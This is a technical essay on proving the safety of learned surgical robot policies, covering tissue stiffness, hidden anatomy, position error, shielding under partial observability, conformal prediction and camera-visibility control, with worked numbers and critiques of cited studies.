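The first proof holds however the tissue changes, because it concerns only the network's arithmetic. Training the policy further on real data, an obvious remedy for the simulation gap, invalidates the proof.

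Tissue matters to the workspace proof because it can bend the instrument or pull it off course. If the arm deflects 1 millimetre for every 2 newtons, a 4-newton force moves the tip 2 millimetres, four times the length of one step in the retraction study. The checked layer inside the limit has to allow for this displacement.

The runtime filter tolerates some error in the assumed stiffness, but perhaps not enough. The retinal filter has a margin of about 1.5 times the assumed stiffness, while the two tissues in the example differ by a factor of four. Engineers could set the filter for the stiffest tissue they expect, but in softer tissue the robot would then approach the force limit at a quarter of the highest safe speed.

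## What cameras and hidden anatomy do to the guarantee

The proofs so far assume that the policy's inputs are correct to within a known error. During an operation, those inputs come from a camera, the robot's joints and scans made days earlier. A vessel may be hidden from the camera under tissue, and a structure that appears on the scan may be several millimetres from where the robot's coordinates place it. Better calibration reduces position errors but does not reveal a hidden vessel. If the policy works directly from images, engineers may also have to define the safety property in terms of pixels, although the hazard is in the body.

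### Two patients who look the same

Suppose two patients have identical camera images, instrument readings and preoperative data. Patient A has only fat under the planned grasping point, while patient B has a vessel running through that fat. A deterministic policy calculates its actions from its observations alone, so it does the same thing in both patients. Remembering earlier images doesn't help if those were the same too.

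Let S_A and S_B be the sets of actions that are safe in each patient. The policy is safe in both only if its action lies in

$$S_A \cap S_B$$

the set of actions that are safe in A and also in B. If no such action exists, no amount of training can produce a safe policy. Choosing at random does not solve the problem either. Every action then harms at least one of the two patients, so the two probabilities of harm add up to at least 1, and one patient faces a risk of at least 50%.

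*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) gives a general form of this argument. It requires the probability of reaching a forbidden state to be exactly zero. Whether any policy can meet this requirement depends only on which states are possible given the observations so far, not on how likely each one is. A vessel that runs under the grasping point in one patient in 10,000 therefore restricts the robot as much as one that does so in half of patients.

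The shield keeps a list of every state the robot could be in and permits an action only if it leaves a safe way to continue, whichever state is the real one. Engineers building it need to know which state changes are possible, but not their probabilities. If the shield only has to avoid forbidden states, the model may include changes that never happen, but it must not omit any that can. In surgery, this would mean including every course the vessel could take.

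The robot can also gather more information before it acts. If it can safely pass an ultrasound probe over the tissue in both patients, and the probe shows the vessel, the observations differ from then on, so the policy can treat the two patients differently.

### When stopping is unsafe

Stopping may be unsafe when the robot is holding tissue under tension, although it often seems to be the action that is safe in every patient. The stiffer tissue from the previous section has a stiffness of 0.4 newtons per millimetre and is damaged above 2 newtons. If the robot stretches it by 4 millimetres and then stops, the force is 1.6 newtons. If breathing then moves the other end of the tissue 3 millimetres further away, the force rises to 2.8 newtons, which is enough to damage the tissue even though the gripper has not moved.

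The gripper could follow the breathing motion, but a controller that did this would need its own safety proof. Opening the gripper removes the force but may drop the tissue onto a blade the surgeon is using.

Carr and colleagues also require that the robot can still reach a goal state, to keep it out of situations with no permitted action. For retraction, the goal could be to have released the tissue and withdrawn the instrument. The shield would then allow a grasp only if the robot could later let go safely in every anatomy consistent with its observations.

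### How position errors use up the workspace

Even when a structure is included in the robot's model of the anatomy, the robot has to allow for errors in position. Suppose registration, which aligns the preoperative scan with the patient, can be off by up to 4 millimetres, breathing can move the organ by up to 3, and the measured tool position can be off by up to 2. In the worst case, these errors add up to 9 millimetres.

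The tool has to work in a corridor 15 millimetres wide between two no-go zones. Let x be its distance from the left-hand zone according to the robot. The real distance could be 9 millimetres less, so x must be at least 9. The distance to the right-hand zone is 15 − x and could also be 9 millimetres less, so x must be at most 6. No position satisfies both conditions. In general, a corridor of width W with an error of up to m on each side leaves a provably safe strip of width

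$$W - 2m$$

which here is −3 millimetres.

The two-patient argument applies here too. If the total error is 9 millimetres in one direction, the real corridor runs from −9 to 6 millimetres on the robot's scale. If the error is 9 millimetres in the other direction, it runs from 9 to 24. The robot gets the same readings in both cases, but the two corridors do not overlap.

Smaller errors would reopen the corridor. Moving the robot only while the ventilator is paused would remove the 3-millimetre allowance for breathing and leave a safe strip 3 millimetres wide. A camera that directly measured the distance to a visible edge could replace the registration error with a smaller measurement error.

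Adding the worst cases is pessimistic if the errors are independent. If 4, 3 and 2 millimetres are 95% bounds on independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero, the 95% bound on their sum is √(16 + 9 + 4), or about 5.4 millimetres. That leaves a strip of about 4.2 millimetres, but the guarantee is now statistical. A registration error also tends to persist throughout an operation, so a patient with an unusually large one would be at risk at every step.

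### Proofs about images

For a policy that acts on images, a complete safety argument needs two statements:

$$\text{hazard in the body} \Rightarrow \text{image} \in X \qquad\quad \text{image} \in X \Rightarrow \text{no unsafe action}$$

where X is the set of images that the engineers check. A verifier can prove the second statement. The first depends on tissue, lighting and optics, so it has to rest on measurements or on a model of the camera.

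Reducing the image to a few numbers, like the 16 brightness values in the colonoscopy study, can make the second statement easier to prove. The proof then covers every combination of those values in the stated ranges, assuming the values still show the hazard. Suppose a vessel covers 2% of one square of the image and is half as bright as its surroundings. It lowers the square's average brightness by only 1%, which a small change in lighting could hide. Two patients who could be told apart from the full images can therefore become indistinguishable after the reduction.

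Engineers can also pass the policy an outline of the important structure. Qian and Ren describe an ultrasound policy that finds the standard view of a neck vessel. A separate network produces a mask marking the vessel, and the policy receives only this mask. The policy succeeded in 91.5% of simulated trials and 80% of real ones. A proof about such a policy would assume that the separate network had marked the vessel correctly.

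Another method keeps the full image. The engineers take a recorded image and consider the set of all images in which each pixel differs from the original by at most ε. If verification succeeds, the policy avoids the unsafe action on every image in that set. They assume that each image in the operation lies within ε of one they have checked. This may hold for sensor noise, but it fails easily when the camera moves. If a sharp edge shifts by one pixel, the pixels along it may change from dark to bright even though the picture looks almost the same.

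A single number can describe some changes to an image, such as a change in brightness. If o is a recorded image, the images b × o with b between 0.8 and 1.2 show the same scene at different brightness levels. The verifier then has to split the range of b instead of the ranges of thousands of pixels. The proof covers that scene at every brightness in the range, but not smoke, blood or a different camera angle.

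### A retraction policy that acts on camera images

An early surgical example shows how sensitive image policies can be. In *Sim-To-Real Transfer for Visual Reinforcement Learning of Deformable Object Manipulation*, Scheikl, Tagliabue and colleagues (2024) trained a PPO policy to retract tissue using only camera images. The paper, accepted in November 2022, presents this as the first transfer of an image-based RL policy from simulation to a real surgical robot.

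The researchers trained the policy on simulated images that a second network had altered to look real. To train that network, they recorded 246 retractions under three lighting conditions, but they did not have to pair each real image with a simulated one. In a manual check of 600 altered images, 6.5% had inconsistent or spurious features. The researchers used seven versions of the network in turn so that the policy would not depend on the quirks of any one version.

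They then ran four tests on a dVRK with a silicone sheet, each from 32 starting positions. The real arm moved in all four, but in the first two, a simulator copied the gripper's position and produced the images.

| Images the policy received | Successes out of 32 | Average steps in collision |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with a policy trained on unaltered images | 32 | 2.9 |
| Simulated and altered to look real | 25 | 12.2 |
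| Real camera images | 16 | 14.6 |
| Real images passed through the altering network | 13 | 18.1 |

The 50% success rate on real images, compared with 100% in simulation, comes from only 32 runs, so the true rate could be between about 32% and 68% (at 95% confidence). Scheikl and colleagues take the first row as evidence that the policy works despite the physical differences between simulation and reality. But the images in that test showed simulated tissue, so the test covers the arm's motion and not how the silicone deformed.

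In three of the 16 failures on real images, the robot grasped the sheet but did not expose the target. The others ran out of time or ended because the gripper put too much stress on the sheet. The stress rule took effect only after the gripper had moved more than 8 millimetres sideways while touching the sheet, so it limited the damage but did not prevent the contact.

The conditions were also favourable, because the target and the attachment points were fixed and the camera had the same calibrated position as in the simulator. During development, some camera positions that looked almost the same to a person made the task impossible to learn. The study includes no formal verification. Its policy takes four colour images of 84 by 84 pixels as input, or 84,672 numbers, while the verified retraction policy takes eight numbers.

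### Measuring how often perception is wrong

Engineers can separate perception from control by having a perception network estimate the state and a controller act on that estimate. If the estimate is a position with an error of at most e, they can cover the error by checking a thicker layer inside each limit, as in the induction over steps. But a network that outputs a category, such as "vessel" or "clear", has error rates rather than a maximum error.

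Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, estimate these rates from labelled data. They calculate a separate confidence interval for how often the network gives each possible output in each true state. For example, if a network never gave the output "clear" in 200 images with a vessel, the 95% interval for that error would run from 0 to 1.8%. A system with 16 states and 16 outputs has 256 such rates. To be 95% sure that all the intervals are correct, their method allows each one a failure probability of only about 0.02% on average, which makes the intervals wider.

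During operation, the shield uses a belief, which gives the probability of each state. After action a and output o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s') \propto Z(o \mid s') \sum_s T(s, a, s')\, b(s)$$

T is the probability of moving from state s to s′, and Z is the probability of output o in state s′. Because Z is known only as an interval, the shield calculates a range of beliefs that is certain to contain the right one if the intervals are correct. It permits an action only if the probability that the action is safe is at least a threshold β for every belief in this range.

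The paper's worked example has two unnamed states, which here can stand for "no vessel" and "vessel". The belief in "no vessel" starts between 40% and 60%. The network reports "clear" with a probability of 70% to 90% if there is no vessel and 20% to 40% if there is one. After one "clear" report, the lowest possible belief in "no vessel" is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 0.54$$

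and the highest is about 0.87. If grasping is safe only without a vessel, a shield with a threshold of 0.6 blocks the grasp.

By the same calculation, a second "clear" report raises the lowest belief to 67%, and nine reports in a row raise it to 99%. This assumes that the network's errors are independent from one image to the next. If the network misses the vessel because fat covers it, it will probably miss the vessel in the next eight images as well. Nine reports then contain little more information than one, and the shield may permit a grasp that it should block. A new camera angle or a different sensor would help more than more images from the same angle.

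### What a belief-based shield guarantees

The main theorem of Scarbro and Mangal has two levels of probability. With confidence λ in the labelled data, the robot stays safe for H steps with a probability of at least

$$(\beta\gamma)^H$$

γ is the lowest probability that an action considered safe in the current state keeps the system in the safe set. The theorem assumes that the robot starts in a safe state, that engineers know how actions change the state, and that the shield always has an action available. If γ is 1 and β is 0.95, the formula guarantees only a 36% chance of staying safe for 20 steps. For 100 steps, the length of a 50-millimetre approach in the retraction study, the guaranteed chance is 0.6%. To guarantee a 99% chance over 100 steps, β would have to be about 0.9999.

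The researchers tested several shields in simulation, with 200 runs for each setting. In the taxiing task, a vehicle must follow the centre line of a runway for 20 steps. In the obstacle task, a robot crosses a grid with 50 states but receives only three different observations. A run fails if it reaches an unsafe state and gets stuck if the shield blocks every action. The table shows the results at each shield's lowest failure rate.

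| What the shield uses | Taxiing: failed / stuck | Obstacles: failed / stuck |
|---|---|---|
| All beliefs allowed by the intervals | 25.5% / 21.5% | 6% / 80% |
| One belief, from average error rates | 35.5% / 15.5% | 16% / 52% |
| The current observation only | 8.5% / 91.5% | about 1–2% / 98–99% |
| The set of possible states | Nearly all runs blocked at the start | about 1–2% / 98–99% |

The last row shows the shield of Carr and colleagues, which treats a state with a probability of 0.01% like one with a probability of 49%. This makes its guarantee strong but allows the robot almost no actions. The belief-based shields let more runs finish, but many more runs failed. Better sensing may help more than a better shield, because in a balancing task where the observations nearly revealed the state, all the shields that the researchers could run kept 97% to 99% of runs safe.

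Tracking all the beliefs is also slow. It was practical for the tasks with 16 and 50 states but not for those with 82 and 344. A model of deforming tissue would need far more states, unless engineers could describe the hazard with a few categories.

### Statistical coverage with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Li and colleagues used to bound the errors of their rope and cloth model, can also make a perception network return a set of possible states instead of a single estimate. Engineers run the network on labelled calibration images and give each result a score that is higher the less the network favoured the true state. They then choose a cut-off so that, for a new image from the same source,

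$$P(\text{true state} \in \text{predicted set}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

With 999 calibration images and α = 0.05, the cut-off is the 950th smallest score. The predicted set contains every state whose score is at or below that cut-off.

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues built a shield on this method in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025). The shield permits an action only if it is safe for every state in the predicted set. If the set contains both "vessel" and "no vessel", the shield permits only actions that are safe in both cases, the same rule as in the two-patient example. Higher coverage requires larger sets, so the robot gets stuck more often.

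Here too, the data in use must follow the same distribution as the calibration data. Once the shield changes what the robot does, the robot reaches different positions and sees different images. The abstract says the shield provides safety guarantees during operation, but the paper leaves guarantees for both single decisions and whole runs to future work. The method establishes coverage only for images like those in the calibration set.

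Coverage is also an average over all cases. If 4% of patients have an unusual vessel, a perception system that misses it in all of them can still reach 95% coverage by doing well in the rest. New patients can differ from those in the calibration data. Qian and Ren report that an ultrasound policy for finding views of the spine succeeded in 92% of trials within the same patients but in only 46% across different patients.

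Scarbro and Mangal compared the conformal shield with their own on the taxiing task, using perception data from the 2025 study. At its lowest failure rate, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%, so only 2% finished safely. The shield that tracks all beliefs failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%, so 22% finished safely.

### Keeping the instrument in view

A robot that controls the camera can at least keep the instruments in view. In *VisionSafeEnhanced VPC*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) designed a controller that moves the laparoscope, the camera used in keyhole surgery, while the surgeon operates the other instruments. The controller uses a CBF to keep the tracked point inside the safe set, a circle in the image.

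The controller plans ten steps ahead with a model of how the arm's joints move the image. Friction and bending make this model inexact, so the researchers added Gaussian process regression. This method learns the model's typical error from recorded movements and also estimates how uncertain that correction is, as a standard deviation σ. The more uncertain the prediction, the further inside the circle the tracked point has to stay. If D is its predicted distance from the centre, the controller requires

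$$D + \kappa\sigma \le r$$

where κ comes from the normal distribution and is 1.64 for a probability of 95%. The paper presents this condition as equivalent to staying inside the circle with the chosen probability at that step, assuming normally distributed errors.

The condition is not quite equivalent to requiring a 95% probability, because 1.64 is the value for an error in one dimension and the image has two. If the predicted point is at the centre of the circle, the error is the same in all directions and r is exactly 1.64σ, then the condition holds but the probability that the point lies inside the circle is only 74%. Under the same assumptions, κ = 2.45 would guarantee 95%. The difference matters little when the circle is much larger than σ. The published list of controller parameters does not include the probability used in the experiments.

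In simulation, the researchers put a 10% error into the geometric model of the arm. The instrument stayed in view 61.73% of the time without a visibility constraint, 98.97% with the barrier alone and 99.98% with the learned correction as well. They then tested the controller on a Toumai, a commercial surgical robot, with three spheres sewn to a surgical drape to represent lymph nodes. Visibility was 99.92% over the full sequence of targets, which would mean about half a second out of view in ten minutes. The paper's conclusion gives a 100% rate for the constraints, but its results for this controller do not support that figure.

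A controller that constantly re-centred the view kept the first target visible 100% of the time, but by the paper's measure it moved the camera about 20 times as much. Wang and colleagues argue that this jitter could make the surgeon uncomfortable.

The robot results are also inconsistent. The paper reports an average violation of 0.0089 circle radii over the full sequence. If violations occurred in only 0.08% of the sequence, the point must have averaged about 11 radii outside the circle during those violations, which is implausible. The two figures may refer to different circles, since the researchers also drew a smaller safety circle inside the field of view.

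On the robot, the tracked point was a weighted average of the two instrument tips and the current target. This average can stay near the centre of the image even when the tips are outside it on opposite sides. A property that protected the patient from an unseen instrument would have to apply to each tip separately. It would also have to account for smoke, blood and tissue in front of the camera, because a tip inside the circle may still be hidden.
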